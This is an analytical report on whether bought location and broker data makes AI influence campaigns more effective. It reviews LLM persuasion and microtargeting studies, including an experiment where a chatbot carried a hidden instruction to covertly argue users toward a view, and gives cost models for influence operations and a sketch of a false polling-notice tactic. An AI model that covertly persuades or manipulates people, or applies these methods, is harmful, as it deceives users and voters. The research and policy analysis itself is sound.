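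The FBI's position on buying location data has changed. In 2023 its director told Congress that the bureau was not then buying location data derived from internet advertising, though it had done so for a pilot project. In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked a new director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools", as FedScoop (2026) reported. He said the information it bought had produced valuable intelligence, according to Uren (2026), but did not say what that intelligence was.

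ODNI published its first report on the intelligence agencies' commercial data in September 2026, with statistics on how much sensitive data they buy and some of what they spend. Federal law enforcement has published nothing comparable. In November, Sherman (2026) argued in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that the report had widened this gap in transparency, and that Congress should make law enforcement agencies disclose what they buy and how they use it.

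These purchases are good evidence that the data is valuable, because agencies that can tap phones and recruit informants still pay for it. American agencies have a particular reason to buy, since they need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history but maintain that they can buy similar records without one. A foreign intelligence service cannot serve a warrant on an American phone company, so commercial data may be even more valuable to it.

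There is less evidence that China and Russia acquire advertising data. A spokesperson for Hybrid CoE, a research centre in Helsinki that advises the EU and NATO, told the reporters in Brussels that it seemed "only logical" for the two countries to do so. The inference is reasonable, but the best-documented buyers are Western governments.

### What AI adds

An analyst who spent ten minutes on each phone's location track could check the 264 phones at the Commission in 44 hours. At the same pace, the 2.6 million identifiers in the Belgian samples would take about 433,000 hours, or more than 200 working years. Ordinary software can already find the likely home and workplace of every phone in such a file. Working out who the owner is and whether they matter is slower, because it requires reading unstructured material.

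Language models can do much of that reading. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that older intelligence platforms joined files through a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number. A language model can also use subject and style to connect texts that share no identifier. In recent studies, AI agents matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some of the participants in interviews that researchers had anonymized. An analyst can also ask for everybody who seems to have a particular trait, such as being likely to join a protest.

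Searches for a rare trait produce many false alarms. Suppose a country of 10 million adults has 1,000 protest organisers, and a model correctly flags 95% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. The resulting list contains 950 organisers and about 100,000 people who are not organisers. A police force that acted on the whole list would visit about 105 uninvolved people for each organiser. For an analyst who plans to investigate further, the list reduces the number of people to check by 99%. The danger is that officials skip that investigation. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that they were right by 20% to 60%.

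This capability became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. The Pentagon had been running Claude on classified systems under a contract that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to exclude the company from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued.

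The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that the limit on surveillance was unnecessary because law and policy already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. The disagreement is largely about whether using bought data counts as surveillance. According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not regard its purchases from brokers as surveillance, so it could promise to obey the law and still analyse the data with AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract, but its terms, as quoted by interface, rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans through commercially acquired data.

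Both companies' terms concern surveillance of people in the United States. They do not protect a Belgian or Taiwanese person whose records an American agency has bought, and they do not bind a foreign intelligence service that runs an openly available model on its own computers. The dispute, which was not about persuasion, is good evidence that the parties take AI analysis of bought data seriously as a means of surveillance.

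### From finding people to persuading them

Data far too poor for mass persuasion can still be used to find one person. Citizen Lab writes that for targeted surveillance, it does not matter if 90% of the data is flawed, as long as it includes the target's device.

Suppose a location file covers a tenth of all phones, and a buyer attaches the right name to only a tenth of those. A foreign intelligence service trying to recruit someone from a ministry with 1,000 employees would find 100 of their phones and name ten of the owners correctly. Ten candidates are plenty, and the service can have someone check the matches and rule out the other 90. An influence operator using the same file on a million voters would find 100,000 phones and name 10,000 owners correctly. In the hypothetical campaign described earlier, tailoring the messages persuaded 200 more people per million, so the same effect among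 10,000 people would persuade two more.

Blackmail and persuasion also require different facts. A blackmailer needs to know something the target has done and wants to hide, which a location history may well contain. A persuader needs to know what would change the target's mind, and a history of visits to a party office may show which side someone is on but not which argument would move them. A blackmailer also learns from the target's response whether the threat worked, while someone trying to shift opinion across a country may never learn which messages had an effect, and so cannot easily correct bad data.

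Location data is more useful for selection. A phone's presence at a church or an army base is a recorded fact, so an operator could use it to pick out churchgoers or soldiers more reliably than through a broker's guess. Interface warns that foreign intelligence services could send disinformation or malware to the phones of security staff they had identified. Reaching a few hundred well-chosen people might justify the expense even if reaching a million ordinary voters would not, though the recipients may still ignore the message.

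Cobwebs also sold tools for contacting people. Its product Lynx managed fake social media accounts for undercover work, and a system called Trapdoor appears to have helped customers use fake web pages to trick people into revealing information. Meta banned the company from its platforms in 2021, saying its customers had frequently targeted activists and opposition politicians. Cobwebs called Meta's report false, and Penlink says some of the products Citizen Lab described no longer exist. A customer with all these tools could have found a person and then approached them under a false name. The known uses targeted individuals and are not evidence that anyone used the tools to change a whole public's opinions.

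### Intimidating an activist abroad

Surveillance of one person can influence a public if many people listen to that person. Mariam Aziz is an invented activist in Hamburg who runs a news channel for 40,000 emigrants and criticises the government of the country they left. The emigrants can vote in that country's elections from abroad, and its government wants the channel silent before the next one.

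Its intelligence service obtains location data for Hamburg through a front company. Spy agencies occasionally use this method, according to interface's *Spy agencies buy bulk data to assess potential targets*. Mariam has spoken at several publicly announced rallies. The data shows hundreds of phones at each rally but very few at all of them, and one of those few is at a block of flats at night. The service sends somebody to confirm that she lives there. Her location history also shows a stop at a primary school every weekday at eight. Mariam then gets an anonymous message that mentions the school, and a week later she closes the channel.

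This counts as an influence operation because the government has changed what 40,000 voters can read before an election. It needed one correctly identified phone and one message, which an official could have written in a minute. A language model might have helped by reading years of her posts, but the frightening part of the message came from the location data. Cost per persuaded person would not be a useful measure of the operation, since it persuaded nobody. If it cost $50,000, the government paid $1.25 for each subscriber who lost the channel.

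Interface writes in general terms that authoritarian governments exploit commercial data to intimidate critics abroad, including journalists and dissidents. Exposing critics' personal information can also intimidate them, as a threat would. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) notes that attacks on journalists' reputations can have a chilling effect on their work. An expert it interviewed said that the data sent to advertising auctions can include a person's political affiliations and mental health.

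The government might next try to frighten everyone who attended the rallies. It would not need their names or tailored messages, because "we know you were there" would be true for everyone on the list. But the list would also include police officers, reporters and passers-by, and a threat sent to a Hamburg police officer could start an investigation. Targeting errors would therefore matter more than in political advertising, where a badly aimed ad costs its sender a fraction of a cent.

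## Whether knowing the recipient makes AI messages more persuasive

The hypothetical activist in Hamburg closed her channel because a message contained one frightening fact about her. An operator who wants to turn a whole public against military aid has no such fact for most recipients and must persuade them instead. In that case, the claim about AI propaganda also depends on its third and fourth premises, that AI can cheaply turn personal data into tailored messages and that those messages persuade more than good untailored ones.

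The evidence for the third premise is strong. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a web application that passed survey participants' answers to the language model GPT-4, which wrote each of them a 200-word political message on the spot. For *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write tailored and generic messages about immigration and schools, then used software to compare the texts. One-sentence summaries of the arguments overlapped heavily, which suggests that GPT-4 had mostly made the same case in different words. This may help explain why the evidence for the fourth premise is weaker.

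### The right comparison

Suppose a researcher measures support for ending military aid on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is 40 among people who read nothing, 44 among people who read a human campaigner's text, 47 among people who read an untailored AI text, and 48 among people who read an AI text tailored to them. Support is eight points higher with the tailored text than with no text, and four points higher than with the human's text. Personal data accounts for only one of those eight points, because an operator without it could gain the other seven with the untailored AI text.

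A fair test of tailoring also needs a strong untailored message for comparison. Most experiments use whatever the same model writes without personal data. A real operator could test dozens of untailored messages and send everyone the most persuasive one, so the experiments may understate how persuasive untailored messages can be.

Researchers report effects in different units. On an agreement scale, a percentage point is a change in the average answer, so a one-point gain could mean that everybody moved by one point or that one person in fifty moved by 50. When the measure is the share of people who support a policy, a one-point gain means one more supporter per hundred. Other studies divide the change by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers are spread, so that readers can compare results from scales of different lengths. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard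 deviation of 30, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is three points.

### Earlier experiments

Campaigners use the term microtargeting for selecting recipients and tailoring messages to them. Much of its reputation rests on Matz and colleagues (2017), who, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), found that people's behaviour changed substantially when persuasive appeals matched their psychological traits. Generative AI might make it possible to automate the method. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four studies of what they called a "manipulation machine" in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, and reported that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality.

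Tappin and colleagues (2023) targeted messages using test results instead of psychological theory. They tried out messages on survey participants, then used machine learning to choose those that worked better on particular demographic groups. Hackenburg and Margetts describe this as the most extensive evaluation until then, and note that it found a significant advantage for targeting on some issues but not others. An operator copying the method would need the results of such an experiment as well as a population dataset.

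Hackenburg and Margetts then compared tailored messages with untailored ones, using four issues and up to nine traits per person. Messages tailored to a participant's real traits moved opinion by an average of 4.83 points, compared with 6.20 for untailored messages. The difference could easily be chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the one the fourth premise implies. On sanctions against China, the untailored message was clearly more persuasive, moving opinion by 11.94 points compared with 7.29. Each additional trait given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

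Other researchers warned against treating this as proof that AI cannot make personalised persuasion work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, explaining that they had tested one model with one way of prompting it and expected later experiments to find some advantage from personalisation.

Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each. All their messages moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, whether tailored or not. The experiments could reliably detect differences of two points or more, so the results rule out a large advantage for tailoring but not a small one.

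### The 81% figure and other comparisons with humans

The best-known figure on this question comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), who recruited 900 people in the United States for 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

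The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data about the participant than when it was a human without that data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying even odds by 1.812 gives a chance of 64.4%, which is how often GPT-4 with data was the more persuasive debater, leaving out ties. The 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of telling GPT-4 about its opponent.

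The same experiment allows a rough estimate of how much personal data contributed. GPT-4 raised the odds of success over the human baseline by 21.9% without personal data and by 81.2% with it, so personal data raised GPT-4's own odds by about 48.7%. The paper originally described this advantage as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected *P* value is 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% fall in the odds to a 127.6% rise. With only about 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, the results are compatible with either a large benefit from tailoring or none.

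Later researchers have sometimes overlooked what the 81.2% figure was measured against. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) correctly mention the human debater in their literature review, but they treat 81.2% as the effect of personalisation when calculating how many participants their own experiment needs. Using 48.7% in their formula would have given an expected effect about two-thirds as large.

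Pooling studies that compare AI with people does not isolate the effect of knowing the recipient. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of the seven, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, gave the AI personal data.

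Advertising research has the same limitation. Meguellati and colleagues showed 400 people advertisements written for particular personality traits, and participants preferred the AI's version to a human expert's 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a second experiment with 800 people, the advertisements used broad appeals such as authority or popularity, and participants preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. Both experiments compared AI-written advertisements with human-written ones, and the two used different advertisements, so the results don't show whether universal appeals work better than tailored ones.

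Newer models have also become more persuasive than ordinary campaign material, even without personal data. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 participants. In their first experiment, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. Part of the advantage may come from the format, since a conversation lasts longer than a 30-to-60-second video and lets the AI answer objections. The experiment did not test tailored messages, but it shows that AI can be highly persuasive without purchased data.

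### Tailoring beside the other levers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate of how much personal data adds to persuasiveness. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

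The team supplied personal data in three ways. In the first experiment, the model received the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. In the second, the researchers also trained some models on past conversations that included the rating, the explanation and nine further traits, such as age, party and trust in AI. The third method gave the same personal data to a reward model, a separate AI system trained to predict which of several replies would change the participant's mind most. Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point.

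| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal data | 0.43 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Using a reward model to choose replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Using a reward model to choose replies, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
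| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personal data made the AI about 5% more persuasive. The hypothetical campaign in the first section was based on a 20% gain, with 1,200 people persuaded instead of 1,000. A 5% gain would bring the total to about 1,050.

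Factual claims seem to explain much of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. The gain from personal data was therefore about the same as that associated with one and a half more claims. The claims did not all have to be true. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the number of claims may matter more than whether they are false.

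Telling a model to argue with facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction helped Claude and Grok but made OpenAI's GPT models substantially less persuasive. On commercial systems, the reward model's gain was 0.63 points, close to the small gain from tailoring messages with personal data.

These methods matter because an operator can use most of them without buying anything from a broker. Anyone can change a model's instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, matching the older GPT-4o, by having a reward model choose its replies. Building the reward model took more than 56,000 recorded conversations, but these came from survey participants, not from a population dataset.

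An AI also learns about a person during a conversation. If Carol Novak replies that she is worried about her mother's care, an untailored chatbot can respond to that in its next message. The 0.43 points are the gain from having information about the person in advance, on top of anything the model learned while talking. Prior data should help more with a single message, since the recipient says nothing the model could learn from, but Hackenburg and Margetts found no clear gain there either, and neither did Argyle and colleagues.

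### What the AI knew about people

In most of these experiments, participants supplied the data themselves. Brokers sell some of the same kinds of data, but they don't sell some of the most useful kinds.

| Study | What the AI or its designers used | Whether brokers sell it |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political traits | Mostly, as records or guesses |
| Salvi and colleagues | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment, political affiliation | Mostly, as records or guesses |
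| Hackenburg and colleagues | Rating of the issue and reasons for it; in some conditions also age, gender, education, party and other traits | Demographics and party, but not the person's reasons |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Openness and neuroticism, from a questionnaire | At best as a guess |

Nobody checked the survey answers against official records. But people taking an anonymous survey have little reason to lie about their age or party, so the models probably had more accurate data than a broker would have sold. A person's own explanation of why they oppose a policy is better still. An operator with a bought file should therefore expect less than the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found, unless some other trait in the file makes up the difference. Brokers hold details that these studies didn't test, such as purchases, charitable donations and whether someone is caring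 for a parent.

Two teams tested what happens when the data about recipients is wrong. Hackenburg and Margetts deliberately gave GPT-4 incorrect traits for some participants. The resulting messages moved opinion by 3.12 points, half as much as untailored messages. On support for NATO, messages tailored to the wrong traits moved opinion by less than one point, compared with 5.62 points for correctly tailored messages and 8.37 for untailored ones.

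*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) studied donations, which are closer to real behaviour than survey answers. Participants received ten cents to keep or divide among six cancer charities, each represented by a short social media post. AI or human authors wrote the posts for a general audience, for people who shared the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or for people with a different profile. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, each tailored post received an average of 13.7% of the ten cents, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for one tailored to a different profile.

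That is a gain of about a quarter of a cent, averaged across human and AI posts. In the second experiment, the AI's posts were also rated for persuasiveness on a seven-point scale. Posts tailored with correct data scored about the same as generic ones (4.93 and 4.94), while posts tailored with wrong data scored lower (4.55).

To estimate roughly how broker errors would change these results, suppose 60% of an operator's profiles are right and 40% are wrong. Based on the averages from Hackenburg and Margetts, its tailored messages would move opinion by about 4.1 points, compared with 6.2 for a generic message. Based on the donation figures from Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, tailoring would still have an advantage, but it would shrink from 2.6% of the ten cents to 1.5%. The wrong profiles in both studies were probably less accurate than a typical broker record, which may have the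 right age but the wrong religion.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Outside a survey, an operator first has to get people's attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

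The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice input and other features of commercial products, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when it fitted naturally. Another 1,106 used an ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income inside a survey. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any subject.

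Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot. The covert chatbot shifted support by one percentage point, which could have been chance, and the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, mentioning it in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to the service for all participants. Even then, 40% of the treated group never encountered the subject. Velez and his co-authors had chosen basic income partly because it comes up naturally when people talk about money and work.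 Conversations about abortion made up just 0.04% of the total.

Lack of exposure only partly explains the weak result. Among people who received the intended argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. These passing remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 from the overt chatbot. The models had larger effects in a separate survey experiment, where a single conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

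Timing exaggerates the gap somewhat. Velez and colleagues measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while some covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the overt conversation about basic income faded at that rate, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert result.

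Participants who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. If the chatbot had argued more often or more forcefully, it might have changed more minds, but its attempts to persuade would probably have been easier to detect.

This experiment does not test the value of bought data. No group received messages based on broker records, and the researchers did not compare tailored arguments with untailored ones. The covert chatbot used participants' survey answers to decide which side to argue. Many participants in all three groups had also uploaded a summary of their preferences from another AI service. The researchers used state voter files to email invitations and to compare their sample with all registered voters, not to tailor what the chatbot said. They sent 4.97 million invitations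 and offered payment, but only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one per thousand invitations.

The experiment more closely resembles a company secretly changing its own popular chatbot than a foreign operator using a purchased data file. The operator would have to start conversations with strangers, much as American campaigns do when they text voters. At the response rate Marty Santalucia's firm reported, 2.5 million texts would start about 25,000 conversations. If each had the full 21-point effect, which is optimistic outside a paid survey, they would change about 5,250 minds, or 0.2% of everyone texted.

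Tailoring that made those conversations 5% more persuasive would persuade about 260 more people, while raising the reply rate from 1% to 1.2% would persuade 1,050 more. Purchased data might therefore be more useful for getting people to reply than for persuading them once they do. The experiments cannot test this because their participants were paid to take part.

### Where tailoring might matter more

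An average across the public can hide a strong effect on a small group. If tailoring added ten points for 2% of people and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.2 points, too small for most of these experiments to detect. An operator that knew who the 2% were could write only to them, but it would need an experiment like the one by Tappin and colleagues to identify them in a population file.

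Tailoring may work better on some people and issues than on others. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages moved people aged 46 or older more than younger people, but they found no difference for gender, education, religion or two other traits, so the age result may be a coincidence. Velez and colleagues report that in experiments by Tappin and colleagues, randomly chosen messages were enough to shift opinion on basic income, but only microtargeting clearly shifted opinion on an immigration policy. An operator may therefore gain more from tailoring on subjects where generic arguments fail. Velez and colleagues accept that microtargeting could still affect politics, but they expect the effect to be modest.

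The same data may be more useful for choosing recipients than for personalizing messages. In the British experiments, the average conversation moved people who initially disagreed with the AI's position by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. This is partly because people who already agree have little room to move. But an operator that used party registration to find likely opponents, and then sent them all the same message, could gain far more than the 0.43 points per conversation from personalization.

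Data about a person's immediate reactions might also work better than a stored profile. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset while a chatbot argued with them. When the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, their views moved an average of 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale than when it did not. That average covers conversations both before and after the researchers told participants about the sensing. The sample was very small, and the researchers also instructed the chatbot to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the sensor readings may not explain the whole effect. A broker could not supply such data in a file, because it describes how someone responds from minute to minute.

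Fear is harder to study because researchers cannot ethically threaten participants. The experiments described here tested arguments and appeals, so they offer little guidance on messages like the one sent to the activist in Hamburg, in which the personal fact was itself the threat.

Personal facts could also help a campaign to reduce turnout. An operator that wanted Carol to stay at home could use her address from the voter file to send her a false notice that the polling place for her street had moved, without needing to change her mind about anything. None of the results above measure whether such a notice would keep people from voting, and its success would depend more on a correct address than on a psychological profile. The operator would hardly need a language model, because a template with blanks for the name and street would be enough.

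## How much bought data saves an AI influence campaign

In the British experiments, personal data made a conversation with an AI about 5% more persuasive. The fifth premise requires that gain to be worth more to a foreign operator than the data costs. Researchers have estimated what it costs to write propaganda and to put a message in front of voters. Adding the brokers' prices to these estimates gives a rough test of the premise.

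### The cost of writing

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) presents an early model of how much money language models could save propagandists. Its numbers are now mostly of historical interest because they come from Russian troll-farm wages between 2014 and 2022 and AI prices in 2023.

Suppose a worker earns *w* an hour and writes *L* posts an hour, so each post costs *w*/*L*. With a language model, the worker reviews drafts instead of writing them, and does so *α* times as fast. Each draft also costs a small fee *IC* for running the model, and only a share *p* of the drafts are usable. A usable post then costs:

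(*w* / (*αL*) + *IC*) / *p*

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs 36 cents. The cost falls to about nine cents per usable post if a model generates drafts for one cent each, reviewing is six times as fast as writing, and three-quarters of the drafts are usable.

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from these ranges. On average, a model began to save money once a quarter of its drafts were usable. When three-quarters were usable, it saved about $3 million over ten million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. AI companies could reduce the savings by catching propagandists and closing their accounts, but not by much if the propagandists could switch to a freely downloadable model. If that model worked 90% as well, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million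 posts.

All of these savings come from labour. The model has no term for audience data, because it covers public posts that anyone might read. It also omits delivery costs and the chance that a reader changes their mind. If an operator instead sent each post to one person and paid 12 cents for that person's record, the record would cost more than the nine-cent post.

### The cost of reaching people

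*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of persuading an American voter with an advertisement and with a chatbot. The two were about equally persuasive in the researchers' earlier survey experiments. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about five points a month later. But a real campaign also has to pay to get people's attention.

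For the advertisement, campaign professionals put the price of a YouTube ad that viewers cannot skip at $50 per thousand viewings, or five cents each. The researchers also asked 12 experts how much of the effect measured in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, which reduced the five-point effect to 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 viewings. At five cents a viewing, that comes to $100 per persuaded voter.

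They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and offered to pay them. They spent $96.35 on ads and $168 on gift cards, and 102 people typed at least one message. Including five cents to run the model, each conversation cost $2.64. If one in twenty people changed their mind, as the five-point effect implies, the cost was $53 per persuaded voter.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Cost per persuaded voter |
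|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta ads without payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ads with payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

These figures do not show that chatbots are cheaper than ads. Chen and colleagues cut the ad's effect by 99% but left the chatbot's effect at its full survey value, and they acknowledge that this may favor the chatbot. With the experts' median answer, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The $53 figure also includes people who typed one message and left. Only 73 of the 102 typed a second message, and if the others were not persuaded, the cost was $73.

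The chatbot would also be hard to use on a large scale. The paid ad reached 8,253 people, and about 1% of them had a conversation. The researchers calculated that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A foreign operator might get fewer, because a university ran the ad and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations.

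### Adding the price of data

The cost per persuaded person, *C*, depends on five quantities:

*C* = ((*d* + *v*) / *r* + *m*) / *e*

- *d* is the price of one person's record.
- *v* is the cost of delivering a message to one person.
- *r* is the share of those people who engage with it.
- *m* is the cost of running the model for each person who engages, plus any payment to that person.
- *e* is the share of those who engage who are persuaded.

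The operator pays *d* and *v* for everyone it approaches, so dividing *d* + *v* by *r* gives the cost of finding one person who engages. Adding *m* gives the full cost of that engagement, and dividing the total by *e* gives the cost of one success.

Suppose a record costs 12 cents, near the bottom of what the Duke University researchers paid for data on service members. Everyone who sees an unskippable ad counts as having engaged with it, so *r* is 1, and *m* is close to zero. Without data, the ad costs 0.05 / 0.0005, or $100 per persuaded person. With a record for every viewer, it costs 0.17 / 0.0005, or $340. Tailoring would have to make the ad 3.4 times as persuasive to cover the cost of the records, but experiments with single messages have found no clear gain from tailoring.

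This threshold depends on the price of the record relative to the price of showing the ad, not on how persuasive the ad is to begin with. If the true effect were 14 times as large, the cost would be about $7 without data and $24 with it, and tailoring would still have to multiply the effect by 3.4. By Google's own figures, unskippable ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand viewings, far below the campaign professionals' estimate. At those prices, the 12-cent record would cost at least about fifteen times as much as showing the ad.

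An operator can also use the same record more than once. Using it for ten ads adds 1.2 cents to each ad and puts the cost per persuaded person at $124, so tailoring has to improve the effect by 24% to break even. A 5% gain would be worthwhile only if the operator used each record for about 48 ads. This assumes that the last ad works as well as the first, and that the person has not moved or changed devices in the meantime.

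For the chatbot, whether bought data saves money depends on when the operator buys it. If the operator waits until somebody replies, then looks up that person by phone number or email, the record adds 12 cents to a conversation that already costs $2.64, bringing the cost per persuaded person to $55. To cover this, tailoring has to make the conversation about 4.5% more persuasive, which is almost exactly the gain in the British experiments. A broker's record would probably help less than the participants' own answers did, so the operator would likely lose a little money.

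If the operator buys records before approaching people, perhaps to tailor the first message, it also pays for the records of people who ignore that message. At 1% engagement, it needs 100 records for each conversation. That adds $12 per conversation and brings the cost per persuaded person to $293. Records on 130 million American adults would cost $15.6 million, in a campaign expected to win 57,000 votes.

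The data might still pay for itself if it led more people to reply. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, showing the ad cost 1.2 cents per person, a tenth of the price of the record, so the reply rate would have to rise about elevenfold to cover the price of the record. At one cent per record, the lowest bulk price the Duke team saw advertised, it would have to rise by about 85%.

Text messages are a special case because the operator needs phone numbers to send them. If it has to buy the numbers anyway, tailoring adds only the price of the personal traits, which was nine cents per person in the itemised quote the Duke team received. NPR reported that some people in the political texting industry doubt AI will improve a medium that voters find annoying. If they are right, the operator will gain little from buying either the numbers or the traits.

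### Paying to choose the audience

The calculation changes if the operator wants to influence only some of the public, such as people who vote irregularly in a few closely divided states. If they make up a tenth of the people an untargeted campaign would reach, nine-tenths of that campaign is wasted, and the cost per relevant person persuaded rises from $100 to $1,000.

With a perfect list of these people at 12 cents per name, the operator pays $340. Even if half the names are wrong, it pays $680, a third less than it would without the list, and it does not need to tailor anything to get these savings.

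In this example, the list is worth buying if more than 34% of the people on it belong to the intended group. In general, the group's share of the list has to be at least 3.4 times its share of the public, so lists are most valuable for reaching small groups. If the group is only 1% of the public, the untargeted ad costs $10,000 per group member persuaded, while the half-wrong list still costs $680. If the group is more than about 29% of the public, even a perfect list is too expensive at this price.

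The savings also depend on the operator being able to buy only the names it wants. Brokers often allow this, as when they sold the Duke team records of service members in chosen areas. If the operator had to buy the whole population file and find the relevant tenth itself, it would pay for ten records per useful name. If it then used each useful name for only one ad, the campaign would cost $2,500 per relevant person persuaded, more than it would without data.

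The price of the record changes most of these results.

| Price of a record | One ad per record | Ten ads per record | Chatbot, records for everyone approached | One ad, half-wrong list for a tenth of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | $100 | $100 | $53 | $1,000 |
| 1 cent | $120 | $102 | $73 | $240 |
| 5 cents | $200 | $110 | $153 | $400 |
| 12 cents | $340 | $124 | $293 | $680 |
| 32 cents | $740 | $164 | $693 | $1,480 |

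At one cent per record, the half-wrong list cuts the cost by three-quarters. At 32 cents, the most the Duke team paid, using the list costs more than having no list. A government that could negotiate a bulk price would therefore benefit much more from the data than a small group buying a few thousand records. Even at one cent, using the record to tailor a single ad is worthwhile only if it makes the ad at least 20% more persuasive.

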